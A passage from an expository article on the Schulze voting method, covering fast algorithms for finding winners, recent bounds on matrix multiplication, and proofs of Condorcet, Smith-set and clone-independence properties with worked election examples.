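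### Testing a single candidate

Sometimes the question is only whether one particular candidate wins. This requires the path strengths from that candidate to the others and from the others back, and Dijkstra's algorithm of 1959 finds both sets in O(m²) time. Starting from the candidate in question, it works as follows:

1. Give every other candidate a provisional value, the weight of the direct link from the starting candidate.
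2. Choose the candidate with the highest provisional value among those not yet settled, and settle that value.
3. For each unsettled candidate, see whether going through the newly settled one gives a stronger path, and raise the provisional value if it does.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every candidate is settled.

It is safe to settle the unsettled candidate with the highest value, because any other path to that candidate would have to enter the unsettled group through a candidate whose value is no higher, so it could not be stronger.

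In the 21-voter election, the search from d starts with provisional path strengths of 1 to a, 17 to b and −3 to c. The algorithm first fixes b's strength at 17. Going through b raises a's strength to 5, and then going through a raises c's to 5. A second search, with all the links reversed, finds that the strongest path from each candidate back to d has strength 3. These paths are all weaker than the ones from d, so no other candidate has a path victory over d, and d is a winner.

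Each round of a search looks through at most m candidates, and there are fewer than m rounds, so a search takes O(m²) time. The table of margins has m(m − 1) entries, so no method that reads the whole table could be much faster. But running this test on every candidate would take O(m³) time again, so finding an unknown winner faster requires a different method.

### Finding the winner by deleting links

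Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2021), in *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, showed how to find a winner in nearly quadratic time without computing any path strengths. Their algorithm deletes the links one at a time, from weakest to strongest, and keeps track of groups in which every candidate can still reach every other. At first, all the candidates form one group. Whenever deleting the link from u to v splits the group it is following, the algorithm continues with the part that contains v.

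This is the right part to follow because v can still reach everyone in the old group. A path from v never needs a link into v, so the deletion has not broken any of v's paths. Members of v's part can therefore reach the rest of the old group along links at least as strong as the one just deleted. The rest can reach them only through a deleted link, and no deleted link is stronger than this one. So no candidate outside v's part has a path victory over anyone inside it. The comparisons within the part do not change either, because any path that leaves it and comes back must use a deleted link, and the remaining links already connect its members at least as strongly.

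In the 21-voter election, the first six deletions remove the negative links and leave all four candidates connected. The seventh removes d's victory over a, but d can still reach a through b. The eighth removes c's victory over d, which was the last link into d. The algorithm then moves to d's group, which has no other members, so d wins.

To handle ties, the algorithm deletes all links of equal weight together and keeps every group that no link enters from outside. In the nine-voter example from Hoag and Hallett, the candidates stay connected until the algorithm deletes the links of weight 1, leaving only the victories of q over r and s over p. No link enters q or s, so these two candidates win.

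The difficult part is checking quickly whether a group has split. Sornat and colleagues use a data structure that Bernstein, Probst and Wulff-Nilsen designed in 2019 for graphs that lose links, and the total expected time is O(m² log⁴ m). This is an average over the algorithm's random choices for any given election. The method is much faster than an m³ algorithm for very large m, but with base-two logarithms and ignoring constant factors, m² log⁴ m falls below m³ only when there are more than 65,536 candidates.

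### Finding the winner with quickselect

Arora and colleagues reduced the time to O(m² log m) with a much simpler algorithm. They adapted quickselect, a method from 1961 for finding, say, the largest item in a list without sorting it. The algorithm keeps a set S of candidates who might still win:

1. Start with every candidate in S.
2. Choose a candidate p from S at random.
3. Run two Dijkstra searches, one for the paths from p and one for the paths to p.
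4. If any candidates in S have a path victory over p, keep only those candidates in S. If there are none, p is a winner, and the search is over.
5. If one candidate is left in S, that candidate is a winner. Otherwise return to step 2.

This works because path victories are transitive. Every candidate left in S has a path victory over every candidate chosen so far. Any candidate with a path victory over the current p would therefore also have one over the earlier choices, and so must still be in S. One more pair of searches from the winner shows whether it has a path victory over every other candidate, in which case the win is unique.

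To see how many rounds this takes, put the candidates in some order that agrees with all the path victories, with the winner first. If the algorithm chooses the candidate in position j, at most j − 1 candidates remain. A random choice therefore at least halves S with probability of one half or more. If R(m) is the expected number of rounds in the worst case, then R(0) = R(1) = 0 and, for larger m,

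R(m) = 1 + (R(0) + R(1) + … + R(m − 1)) / m

Arora and colleagues derive R(m) = ln m + O(1) from this recurrence. The recurrence gives 19/12, or about 1.6 rounds, for the four candidates of the 21-voter election, and about seven rounds for a thousand candidates. Seven rounds and the final check require sixteen searches of roughly a million steps each, while Floyd–Warshall requires almost a billion checks. An unlucky run takes longer but still returns the correct answer.

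Ordinary quickselect is faster still, because it works on a shrinking list. Here each search must go through the whole graph, because the strongest paths between the remaining candidates may run through candidates who can no longer win. Arora and colleagues give a four-candidate example in which leaving those candidates out produces the wrong winner, and the same can happen in the 21-voter election. Suppose the algorithm first chooses b. The other three all have path victories over b, so S becomes a, c and d. If b were removed from the graph, only a cycle would remain, in which a beats c by 7, c beats d by 3 and d beats a by 1. Candidate a would win because its defeat is the weakest. But d's strongest paths to a and c both run through b and have a strength of 5, so d wins when b stays in the graph.

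The algorithm can find all k tied winners in expected O(km² log m) time. After finding one winner, it sets aside that candidate and everyone the candidate has a path victory over, then searches among the rest. This is faster than the link-deleting algorithm when there are few winners, but slower when a large share of the candidates tie.

### The full order and matrix multiplication

Neither of these algorithms gives the complete order of path victories, which requires the strengths for all pairs. The fastest known method for large m is based on matrix multiplication. In an ordinary matrix product, the entry in row j and column k is the sum over i of A[j,i] × B[i,k]. If max replaces the sum and min replaces the multiplication, the product of the margin table with itself gives the strengths of the strongest paths of exactly two links. With infinity on the diagonal, the product also includes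 direct links. Multiplying the result by itself covers paths of up to four links, and repeating this covers up to eight, so about log₂ m products cover every path.

Computing a max-min product entry by entry takes m³ steps. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ordinary matrix multiplication can be done faster, in about m^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach. In 2009 Duan and Pettie used fast ordinary multiplication to compute the max-min product, which gives all the path strengths in O(m^((3+ω)/2)) time, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of m.

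Arora and colleagues state this as O(m^2.68567), based on the bound ω ≤ 2.37134, which is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the result to every field, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit algorithm for matrices of whole numbers. The upper bound lowers the exponent for the full order to 2.625. In November OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, which makes ω exactly 9/4, and formalised this value in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains how the argument works. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, which would have given an exponent of 2.5, but the lower bound means that faster multiplication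 of square matrices cannot bring this formula below 2.625.

The same figure replaces 2.68567 as the best bound Arora and colleagues know for finding a winner without random choices. The O(m² log m) bound does not involve ω, so it is unchanged.

The bounds that depend on ω don't matter at ordinary election sizes. Pass calls the new multiplication algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constant factors are enormous. With a hundred candidates, an ordinary computer finishes the 970,200 checks of Floyd–Warshall in a fraction of a second. Very large tables arise outside elections, for instance when researchers combine many rankings from a data set. For such cases, Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2018) divided the work among many processors, and Sornat and colleagues cite the 2018 experiments as evidence that this approach scales well.

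### How fast the ballots can be counted

The nearly quadratic algorithms start from a finished table of margins, but Sornat and colleagues also studied how quickly one can find a winner from the ballots. They showed that counting the voters who prefer one candidate to another, for every pair, is a case of a known problem, the dominance product. Given two tables of numbers A and B, the dominance product is the number of k, for every i and j, for which A[i,k] is at most B[k,j]. For an election, let A[x,v] be the position of candidate x on voter v's ballot, and let B[v,y] be the position of y minus one half. Then A[x,v] is at most B[v,y] exactly when voter v ranks x above y, so the dominance product gives N[x,y] for every pair. Subtracting one half keeps ties from being counted.

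This gives a faster way to count. The method divides each ballot into s sections of about m/s candidates. It compares candidates in the same section directly, which takes about nm²/s comparisons over all the ballots. For candidates in different sections, it makes two tables of zeros and ones. One records which section each candidate is in, and the other records which sections come before each candidate. Multiplying the tables counts all the comparisons between sections at once. More sections mean fewer direct comparisons but larger tables, so the best s balances the time spent comparing candidates against the time spent multiplying tables.

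With square matrix multiplication, the resulting bounds depend on ω. This table compares them for the earlier bound on ω and for 9/4:

| Task | Bound | ω = 2.3713 | ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path strengths, from margins | m^((3+ω)/2) | m^2.686 | m^2.625 |
| Margins, when n is at least m^((ω−1)/2) | n·m^((1+ω)/2) | n·m^1.686 | n·m^1.625 |
| Margins, with fewer voters | n^((2ω−4)/(ω−1))·m² | n^0.542·m² | n^0.4·m² |

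If there are about as many voters as candidates, counting therefore takes about m^2.625 steps. Methods for rectangular matrices are slightly faster, because the tables of zeros and ones are longer in one direction than the other. *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (Uznański, 2026) obtains an exponent of about 2.589 for another problem that reduces to dominance products, and the same calculation applies to ballots.

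Conversely, Sornat and colleagues also proved that any fast way of computing the margins from n ballots on 2n candidates would give an equally fast way of computing dominance products, apart from the time to sort the entries. The proof turns the rows of one table and the columns of the other into candidates, and each voter ranks them by their entries in one position. Researchers believe that dominance products of two r-by-r tables need about r^2.5 steps, because nobody had found a faster method in 30 years.

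This leaves open the possibility of finding the winner without computing all the margins. Sornat and colleagues gave evidence that this would not be faster either, using the related question of whether there is a row i of A and a column j of B such that A[i,k] is at most B[k,j] for every k. They construct an election with 10r − 2 voters and 2r + 2 candidates, including a candidate u for each row, a candidate v for each column and a special candidate W. Each v beats W by 2r. No link into any u is stronger than 2r − 2, so no path from W to a u can be stronger either. The margin of a u over a v is 2r if their row and column meet the condition, and at most 2r − 4 if they do not. If such a pair exists, there is a path of strength 2r from some u through a v to W, and W loses; otherwise W wins. A quick test of whether W is a winner would therefore answer the question about the tables just as quickly,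 and researchers believe that this question also needs about r^2.5 steps.

These lower bounds rest on a belief that has weakened since 2021. Uznański combines the new rectangular bounds with other work from 2026 to find shortest paths between all pairs of points in a directed graph with equal link lengths in O(n^2.4999) time, where n is the number of points. Nobody had previously got below an exponent of 2.5 for that problem either. The result does not speed up ballot counting, and the gap between exponents of 2.5 and 2.589 for dominance products remains open.

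## Why a Condorcet winner always wins

If a withdraws from the 21-voter election, c becomes the Condorcet winner, beating b by 9 and d by 3. The largest remaining margin is d's 17 over b, but it cannot help d against c. Any path from d to c must end with a link into c, and both of those links are defeats, −9 from b and −3 from d. The direct link from c to d already has a strength of 3.

The same reasoning works for any Condorcet winner w and any rival x:

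- The direct link from w to x is a victory, so P[w,x] is at least as strong as that victory.
- Every path from x to w ends with a link into w from some candidate y. Since w beats y, that link is a defeat, and the path can be no stronger than its weakest link.

With margins, this means P[w,x] > 0 > P[x,w], so w has a path victory over every rival and is the only winner. But Moulin (1988) proved that under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, extra ballots can hurt the candidates they favour.

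### The Smith set, Condorcet losers and solid majorities

The argument also works for groups. Let B be any group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it, and take a candidate a in B and a candidate x outside. The direct link from a to x is a victory. Any path from x to a must include a link from an outsider to a member of B, and that link is a defeat for the outsider. Every member of B therefore has a path victory over every outsider. The Smith set is the smallest such group, so the Schulze winners always belong to it, and Smith's objection to minimax does not apply to the Schulze method.

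A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses to every other candidate. In this case B consists of everyone else, so the Condorcet loser comes last. Suppose a fifth candidate, e, joins the 21-voter election. Ten voters rank e first and the other eleven rank e last. Candidate e has the most first choices but loses to a, b, c and d by 11 votes to 10. Minimax elects e because e's worst defeat is by 1 vote, while d's is by 3. *Stable Voting* (2021) lists minimax among the rules that can elect a Condorcet loser. Under the Schulze method, every path from e begins with a link of −1, and the order is d, a, c, b, e.

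Under the majority criterion for solid coalitions, if more than half of the voters rank every member of a group of candidates above everyone else, the winner must come from that group, even if those voters disagree on its best member. The Schulze method meets this criterion by the result for B, because those voters alone give each member a majority over each outsider.

Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer all three candidates of one party to the only candidate of another, and split their first choices among the three 20, 18 and 17. The other party's candidate has 45 first choices and wins if only first choices count. The Schulze method elects one of the three, however the 55 voters rank them among themselves. If a majority prefers just one candidate to all others, the criterion requires that candidate to win.

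The Smith set can narrow the choice even without a solid coalition, because each victory over an outsider may come from a different majority.

### What the proofs assume about link strength

The proofs for Condorcet winners and the Smith set require every victory to be stronger than every defeat. The full assumption also covers ties, which matter later: every victory is stronger than every tie, and every tie is stronger than every defeat. Margins satisfy this assumption because they are positive for victories, zero for ties and negative for defeats.

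Schulze derives the assumption from two simpler ones. The first is positive responsiveness. The second is that if one link is stronger than another, reversing both links reverses their order of strength. Let 5–3 denote a link with five voters in favour and three against. A tie is its own reverse, so if 6–6 were stronger than 3–3, reversing both would make 3–3 stronger than 6–6, a contradiction. All ties are therefore equally strong. By positive responsiveness, 5–3 is stronger than 3–3, and 6–6 is stronger than 6–8. So the victory 5–3 is stronger than the defeat 6–8, even though the defeat has more voters in favour.

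A program that used N[x,y] alone as the strength of every link would get this comparison wrong. Ballots with equal rankings could then stop a Condorcet winner from winning, as seven voters are enough to show:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | w and x equal, then y |
| 2 | y, then w and x equal |
| 2 | w, x, y |
| 1 | x, y, w |

Candidate w beats x by two votes to one and y by four to three, so w is the Condorcet winner. But five voters prefer x to y and three prefer y to w, so if strength is measured by raw vote counts, the path x, y, w has a strength of 3. No path from w to x has a strength above 2, so x wins. Schulze's definition of winning votes avoids this error by ranking all victories above all ties, and all ties above all defeats, before comparing the number of votes.

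The problem disappears when every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, because raw counts and margins then put the links in the same order.

### Removing candidates outside the Smith set

Candidates outside the Smith set cannot win or affect who wins. Let B again be a group whose members each beat every outsider. Suppose e and f belong to B and d does not. Any path between e and f through d has to re-enter B, so it includes a step from an outsider to a member of B, which the outsider loses.

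First, suppose e has a path victory over f. Then P[e,f] is at least as strong as the direct link from e to f, and stronger than the direct link from f to e. At least one of these links is not a defeat, so the strongest path from e to f is at least as strong as a tie. This path therefore includes no defeat and stays inside B. Removing d leaves it intact and creates no stronger path from f to e, so e keeps the path victory.

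If neither e nor f has a path victory over the other, P[e,f] and P[f,e] are equal, and both are at least as great as the strength of either direct link. Neither strongest path runs through d, so removing d changes neither strength. Removing d therefore neither creates nor destroys a path victory within B. By a similar argument, removing a member of B does not change the order among the outsiders.

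An organisation can therefore delete all candidates outside the Smith set before it computes any paths. This is safer than deleting all candidates who can no longer win, which gave the wrong result in the quickselect example because b could not win but belonged to the Smith set.

Holliday and Pacuit call this property independence of Smith-dominated alternatives. They point out that it implies the Smith criterion, because removing a winner from outside the Smith set would have to change the result. It also means that two elections with the same Smith set and the same rankings of its members must have the same winners, however voters rank the other candidates. The method proposed in *Stable Voting* has this property only when no two margins are equal, because it may use candidates outside the Smith set to break ties. The proof for the Schulze method also works when margins are equal.

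Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026) point out in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* that removing either a Condorcet loser or a candidate whom every voter ranks below all the others never changes the winners. The second case matters because such a candidate may be easy to add to an election for strategic reasons.

### Why full independence of irrelevant alternatives fails

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a much stronger condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* defines it as the requirement that the comparison of any two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two. Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no procedure for combining rankings meets this condition together with a few others, including one that rules out a dictator.

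Three candidates are enough to show that the Schulze method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing d from the 21-voter election leaves only the cycle of a, c and b, and a wins because its defeat by b is the smallest. Now suppose every voter moves c to the bottom of the ballot. No voter has changed their ranking of a and b relative to each other, but b now beats both rivals and wins. b also wins if c withdraws instead.

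The violation comes from the cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, other candidates can withdraw without changing the winner, because the Condorcet winner still beats everyone who remains.

Sometimes it takes more than one withdrawal to change the result. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* gives an election with these margins:

| Victory | Margin |
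|---|---|
| a over c | 12 |
| c over b | 10 |
| a over d | 8 |
| d over b | 6 |
| b over a | 4 |
| c over d | 2 |

Candidate a wins. If c withdraws, the path a, d, b still has a strength of 6, which exceeds the 4 of b's direct victory over a. If d withdraws, a still beats b through the path a, c, b. Candidate b wins only if both c and d withdraw.

Schulze also proves that when an election has a sole winner and at least one loser, some loser can always withdraw without changing the result. The winner's strongest paths to the other candidates can be chosen to form a tree, and at least one loser is at the end of a branch. The tree's paths to the other losers don't run through that candidate, so the withdrawal leaves them intact, and it cannot strengthen any path back to the winner. In the 21-voter election, d's strongest paths all lie along d, b, a, c, so c can withdraw and d still wins.

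In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) combine Coherent IIA, a weaker form of Arrow's condition, with five axioms that many known methods satisfy. They prove that the six together single out a different method, Split Cycle, which discards the smallest majority in every cycle and elects all the candidates left undefeated. Under Split Cycle, a candidate can defeat another only by beating them directly. The Schulze method ranks a above b in the 21-voter election even though b beats a, so path victories cannot satisfy all six axioms.

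### Candidates who tie but never lose

A weak Condorcet winner w loses to nobody but may tie with some rivals. It is always among the Schulze winners. The direct link from w to any rival x is a victory or a tie, so P[w,x] is at least 0. Every path from x to w ends with a link from a candidate who ties with or loses to w, so P[x,w] is at most 0. Therefore no rival has a path victory over w.

But w may share the win with a candidate who lost a contest. Suppose w ties with x, y and z, while x beats y by 6, y beats z by 4 and z beats x by 2. Some set of ballots produces these margins, because they are all even. Candidate x has path victories over y and z, and the strongest paths to and from w all have strength 0. So w and x both win, even though x lost to z.

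Schulze shows that a rule that elects only weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any is open to two of the old objections to minimax. Reversing every ballot in this example reverses the cycle, but w still ties with everyone. The rule would therefore elect w alone both times, first as the best candidate and then, with the ballots reversed, as the worst.

The other problem is clones. Suppose a and b are the only candidates and they tie. Any rule must elect at least one of them, say a. Now replace a with three clones who form a cycle and each tie with b. Only b is now a weak Condorcet winner, so the rule would elect b alone, and a's side would lose its place among the winners by nominating more candidates. The same argument works with b in place of a.

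Even so, only candidates who tie with w can share the win. If w beats x, the direct link from w to x is stronger than any path from x back to w, because the last link in such a path comes from a candidate who ties with or loses to w.

If a candidate wins no contest and loses at least one, any opponent who beat them has a path victory over them, because every path from the candidate to that opponent begins with a tie or a defeat. A candidate who ties with everyone is among the winners but never the only one.

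Ties can also make the Smith set much larger, since its members must beat every outsider. In February 2011 the Pirate Party used the Schulze method to choose the top candidate on its list for the Berlin House of Representatives, with seven candidates and 106 valid ballots. Magalski, Baum and Mayer formed a cycle, and Magalski tied with Wittich. Because of that tie, the Smith set had to include Wittich. It then had to include the candidates whom Wittich had not beaten, and so on until it contained all seven.

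The Schwartz set handles such cases better. It excludes any candidate whom another candidate beats through a chain of victories, if no chain of victories leads back. Schulze winners also always belong to this set, because a chain of victories has positive strength, while a path that includes a tie or a defeat does not. In Berlin, the set contained only Magalski, Baum and Mayer, and Magalski won.

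## Why near-identical candidates do not change the result

In 1969, residents of a Canadian city being formed by a merger voted on its name. Thunder Bay won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for Lakehead and 8,377 for The Lakehead. Polls had found that a majority preferred The Lakehead to Thunder Bay, but that majority split its votes between the two nearly identical names.

Opponents sometimes split a candidate's vote on purpose. In 2020 the Florida state senator José Javier Rodríguez lost his seat by 48.51% to 48.53%, while a candidate named Alex Rodríguez, who was on the ballot to confuse the senator's supporters, took 2.96%. Schulze considers referendums even more vulnerable to this than elections, because it takes little effort to write several versions of the same proposal.

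### Clone sets and clone independence

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, turned the complaint about vote splitting into a precise condition. A clone set is a group of candidates whom every voter ranks together, with no outsider in between. Voters may disagree about the order within the group. A voter who ranks an outsider equal to one clone must rank that outsider equal to all of them.

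Now suppose several clones replace a single candidate d, taking d's place on every ballot. A method is clone independent if two things always hold:

- At least one of the clones wins if d won before, and none of them wins if d lost.
- Each outsider wins if that outsider won before, and loses otherwise.

The condition does not specify which clone should win. It also does not cover spoilers who are not clones of the candidate they harm.

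Holliday and Pacuit illustrate the condition with the presidential election of 2000 in Florida. They take the real vote totals and imagine that each candidate's supporters had all submitted the same ranking:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2,912,790 | Bush, Gore, Nader |
| 2,912,253 | Gore, Nader, Bush |
| 97,488 | Nader, Gore, Bush |

In this example, no voter ranks Bush between Gore and Nader, so Gore and Nader form a clone set. If only first choices count, Bush wins by 537 votes with Nader running, but Gore wins by 96,951 without him, so counting first choices is not clone independent. The Schulze method elects Gore in both cases because he is the Condorcet winner with or without Nader. Holliday and Pacuit note that in the real election some voters would surely have ranked Bush between the other two.

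The damage in this example comes from the voters who prefer the clone to the original. If everyone had ranked Nader directly below Gore, Gore would have kept all his first choices. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) proves that counting first choices is the only rule that has this limited protection against clones while also treating all voters alike, treating all candidates alike and behaving consistently when two electorates merge.

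A clone can also help the candidate it resembles. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower on each ballot. In an example by Goto, two voters prefer x to y and three prefer y to x, so y wins by three points to two. If x′ then enters and everyone ranks x′ directly below x, x wins by seven points to six. Under such a rule, a party gains by nominating as many candidates as it can.

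### How clones defeat the minimax winner

In the 21-voter election, both minimax and the Schulze method elect d. Replace d with three clones, d1, d2 and d3, and let the voters order them in a cycle:

| Voters | Order of the clones |
|---|---|
| 7 | d1, d2, d3 |
| 7 | d2, d3, d1 |
| 7 | d3, d1, d2 |

Now d1 beats d2, d2 beats d3 and d3 beats d1, each by 14 votes to 7. No voter has changed their mind about a, b or c, or about how any of them compares with the d's. But each d now has a defeat by a margin of 7, which changes the minimax result:

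| Candidate | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 |
| b | 17 | 17 |
| c | 7 | 7 |
| d, or each of its clones | 3 | 7 |

Minimax elects a, whose worst defeat is now the smallest. The supporters of d lose because they disagreed about which of the d clones they liked best.

Under the Schulze method, the strongest path from each d to a still runs through b and has a strength of 5. Every path from a to any d must enter the group of clones, and the strongest link into that group is still c's victory, by 3. Each d therefore has a path victory over a, by 5 to 3. The three clones tie with one another because the victories in their cycle are equally strong, but a loses whichever of them wins the tie-break.

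### The proof of clone independence

Suppose a clone set K replaces candidate d. The proof compares path strengths before and after the replacement.

**Links to outsiders stay the same.** Each voter now ranks an outsider x relative to every clone as they ranked x relative to d. The counts for x against each clone therefore match the old counts for x against d, and so do the link strengths, by any of the four measures. Links between outsiders do not change either, so the only new links are inside K.

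**Paths from an outsider to a clone keep their strength.** Replacing d with a clone g in the strongest old path from x to d gives a path from x to g with the same strength, so P[x,g] is at least as great as the old P[x,d]. It cannot be greater. If we end the strongest new path from x to g at its first clone and replace that clone with d, we get a path from x to d in the old election. This path is at least as strong as the new one, because ending a path early cannot weaken it.

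**Paths from a clone to an outsider also keep their strength.** The same argument applies, except that the shortened path starts at the last clone on the new path.

**Paths between two outsiders keep their strength.** If the strongest old path from x to y ran through d, any clone can take d's place. If the strongest new path visits several clones, d can replace everything from the first clone to the last. In the example above, the path a, c, d1, d2, b becomes a, c, d, b. Again, this only removes links, so it cannot weaken the path.

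These comparisons show that the path victories among outsiders are the same as before, and that each clone has exactly the path victories over outsiders, and suffers exactly the path victories from them, that d did. The result for the winners follows:

- If d won, no outsider has a path victory over any clone. Path victories cannot form a cycle, so there is at least one clone over whom no other clone has a path victory. That clone wins.
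- If some outsider had a path victory over d, that outsider now has one over every clone, and none of them wins.
- An outsider who won before still wins, since the clones have no path victories that d did not have. An outsider who lost before still loses, since whoever had the path victory either remains in the election or has clones who have it too.

None of these comparisons depends on the size of the links inside the clone set. Minimax is not clone independent because it counts a defeat by a clone the same as a defeat by an outsider. Copeland's method, which counts pairwise victories, is not clone independent either.

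### Clones can tie when one of them should win

Clone independence guarantees that the right group of clones wins, but the winner within that group may not be the clone who would win if only the clones ran. For example, d could be split into only two clones, d and d′, with 11 voters preferring d and 10 preferring d′. If these two were the only candidates, d would win, but in the full election they tie. The path d, b, a, c, d′ and the path d′, b, a, c, d each have a strength of 3, so both are stronger than d's direct victory over d′, which has a margin of 1.

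The Schulze method violates composition consistency, a stronger condition than independence of clones that Laffond, Lainé and Laslier studied in 1996. It requires that if the winner belongs to a set of clones, it is the candidate the method would choose from that set alone.

The violation follows a simple formula. Let L be the strength of the strongest route that leaves the clone set and comes back. All clones have the same links to outsiders, so L is the same whichever clone the route starts from and whichever it returns to. A path between clones g and h either stays inside the set or includes such a route. So if Q[g,h] is the strength of the strongest path from g to h when only the clones run, then in the full election

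P[g,h] = max(Q[g,h], L)

If g has a path victory over h within the set, it keeps that victory in the full election as long as Q[g,h] is greater than L. Otherwise the routes outside the set make the two tie. For the clones of d, L is 3, so margins of 1 and 3 have no effect. To win alone, d would need to lead d′ by at least 13 votes to 8.

If d had been a Condorcet winner, every route back into the clone set would have ended with a defeat, L would have been negative, and no victory among the clones would have disappeared. So the problem arises only when there is a cycle or a tie between the clone set and the outsiders.

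### Schulze's repair

Schulze's fuller definition of the method restores composition consistency. What it does depends on where the outside route has its weakest link. Splitting each candidate of the 21-voter election in turn produces every case:

| Candidate split | Strongest outside route | Strengths of its links | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, c, b, a′ | 7, 9, 5 | into the pair |
| b | b, a, c, b′ | 5, 7, 9 | out of the pair |
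| c | c, b, a, c′ | 9, 5, 7 | between two outsiders |
| d | d, b, a, c, d′ | 17, 5, 7, 3 | into the pair |

When the weakest link leads into the pair, the two return routes end with different links of equal strength. For d and d′, these are c's victories over each of them. Schulze first applies the method to the pair alone, where d wins by 11 votes to 10. The link from c to d′ then counts as slightly stronger than the one from c to d. This makes the path from d to d′ slightly stronger than the path back, so d finishes ahead. If the weakest link leads out of the pair, the preferred clone's outgoing link counts as the stronger one instead.

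This cannot work when c splits, because the route from c to c′ and the route from c′ to c have the same weakest link, b's victory over a. Schulze then forbids the shared link and computes the two strengths again. Suppose 12 voters prefer c and 9 prefer c′. With the link from b to a forbidden, c reaches c′ directly, with a strength of 3, while c′ reaches c only through d and a, with a strength of 1, so c ranks ahead of c′. If the two strengths were still equal because of another shared link, that link would be forbidden too, and so on.

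Forbidding links also ranks pairs below the winner that were left unranked. In the 63-voter election, the link that x and y shared was z's victory over w. Without it, x's direct win over y places x above y, and the order becomes w, x, y, z. Schulze proves that the completed order has no cycles, even when different pairs require different forbidden links.

Another repair works for any rule that treats the candidates alike. It replaces each clone set with one stand-in and applies the rule to the stand-ins. It then applies the rule within the winning set, and repeats this if that set contains smaller clone sets. Overlapping clone sets need a special rule. They arise when every voter ranks a series of groups in one fixed order or its exact reverse. A majority vote between any two of the groups then decides which end of the series wins.

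The two-stage procedure makes it easy for politicians to see that they need not withdraw in favour of a near-identical colleague, because the first stage decides which side wins before anyone compares the colleagues. Under clone independence alone, they also need not withdraw to protect their side's chances, but they would have to follow the proof above to see why.

Both repairs depend on the candidates being exact clones. In the example with d and d′, one voter with the ranking b, a, d′, d, c might move c up one place, between d′ and d. A majority of 11 voters still prefers d to d′. But c now beats d by 5 and d′ by only 3, so the path from d′ through b, a and c to d has a strength of 5, while no path from d to d′ is stronger than 3. As a result, d′ wins despite the majority's preference for d, because one voter changed their opinion of c.

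### Ties for the win

An organisation can still lose clone independence through its tie-breaking rule. If it draws lots among the tied winners, a party with three tied clones has three entries in the draw instead of the one it would have had with a single candidate.

The random adjustment that Arora and colleagues propose has a less obvious version of this problem. In the first section's example, three voters have the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each victory has a margin of 1, so all three candidates tie, and ordering the links at random gives each a 1/3 chance of winning. Suppose x′ is added directly below x on every ballot. Candidate x can now reach y either directly or through x′, so x wins whenever the link from z to x is weaker than the link from y to z and weaker than at least one of the two links into y. This happens in 10 of the 24 possible orders of those four links,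 so adding the clone raises x's chance of winning from 1/3 to 5/12.

Using a randomly drawn ballot to choose between the tied winners avoids both problems. Every ballot ranks the clones together, so it ranks a clone above a tied outsider exactly when it would have ranked the original above that outsider. In the example, x's chance remains 1/3. For the same reason, Schulze's fuller definition uses the ballots in random order to choose between links of equal strength. Ranked pairs, which Tideman proposed together with the clone criterion, also needed a special tie-breaking rule, and Zavist and Tideman (1989) added one in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*.

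In one situation, no fair tie-break can keep the other candidates' chances the same when clones replace a candidate. Suppose every voter ranks d and x equal, and d and x each win with probability 1/2. If two clones replace d and every voter ranks all three candidates equal, each must win with probability 1/3, so x's chance falls. Schulze's definition of clone independence for random outcomes makes an explicit exception for this case.

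### Candidates who are almost clones

In a large election, some voter will almost always rank another candidate between two similar ones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures in two ways how far a pair is from being perfect clones. The first, α, is the share of voters who do not rank the two next to each other. The second, β, is the average number of candidates between them on a ballot. Both are zero for perfect clones.

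In the 21-voter election, 17 voters rank c and d next to each other. The other four rank the candidates d, b, a, c, with two candidates between d and c, so α is 4/21, or 0.19, and β is 8/21, or 0.38. For b and d, five voters put one candidate in between, so α and β are both 5/21, or 0.24. The closest pair in the election is therefore c and d by α, but b and d by β. Both pairs have a lower α than the average over all pairs, which is always (m − 2)/m with m candidates, or 0.5 here.

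One might hope that a clone-independent method would also cope with candidates who are close enough to being clones. Delemazure proves that no method that follows the majority between two candidates can always do so. Take 21 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | x, y, z |
| 10 | z, y, x |
| 1 | x, z, y |

Here x beats both rivals by 11 votes to 10, so the Schulze method elects x. Only one voter separates x and y by ranking z between them, so y should win if x withdraws, but z beats y by 11 to 10. A method that elected y or z instead would also fail. Because y and z are perfect clones, one would have to win if the other won and then withdrew, but x beats them both. With more voters in the two large groups, the share who separate x and y can be made arbitrarily small.

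This is a demanding condition, because the voters who separate two candidates may see a large difference between them. Delemazure therefore considers a weaker one, which requires only that at least one of the two can withdraw without changing which other candidates win or whether the pair includes a winner. The Schulze method meets this weaker condition for every pair in a three-candidate election with a single winner. More generally, it does so whenever no pair of candidates ties and the Smith set has at most three members.

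The 21-voter election has four candidates in its Smith set. The pair b and d fails even the weaker condition, because d wins when both run but a wins if either withdraws. The pair c and d meets the weaker condition, because d still wins without c.

Delemazure shows that with four candidates, such violations can occur however close the pair is. Here is his construction with 1,300 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
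|---|---|
| 644 | w, x, y, z |
| 637 | z, x, y, w |
| 10 | y, z, x, w |
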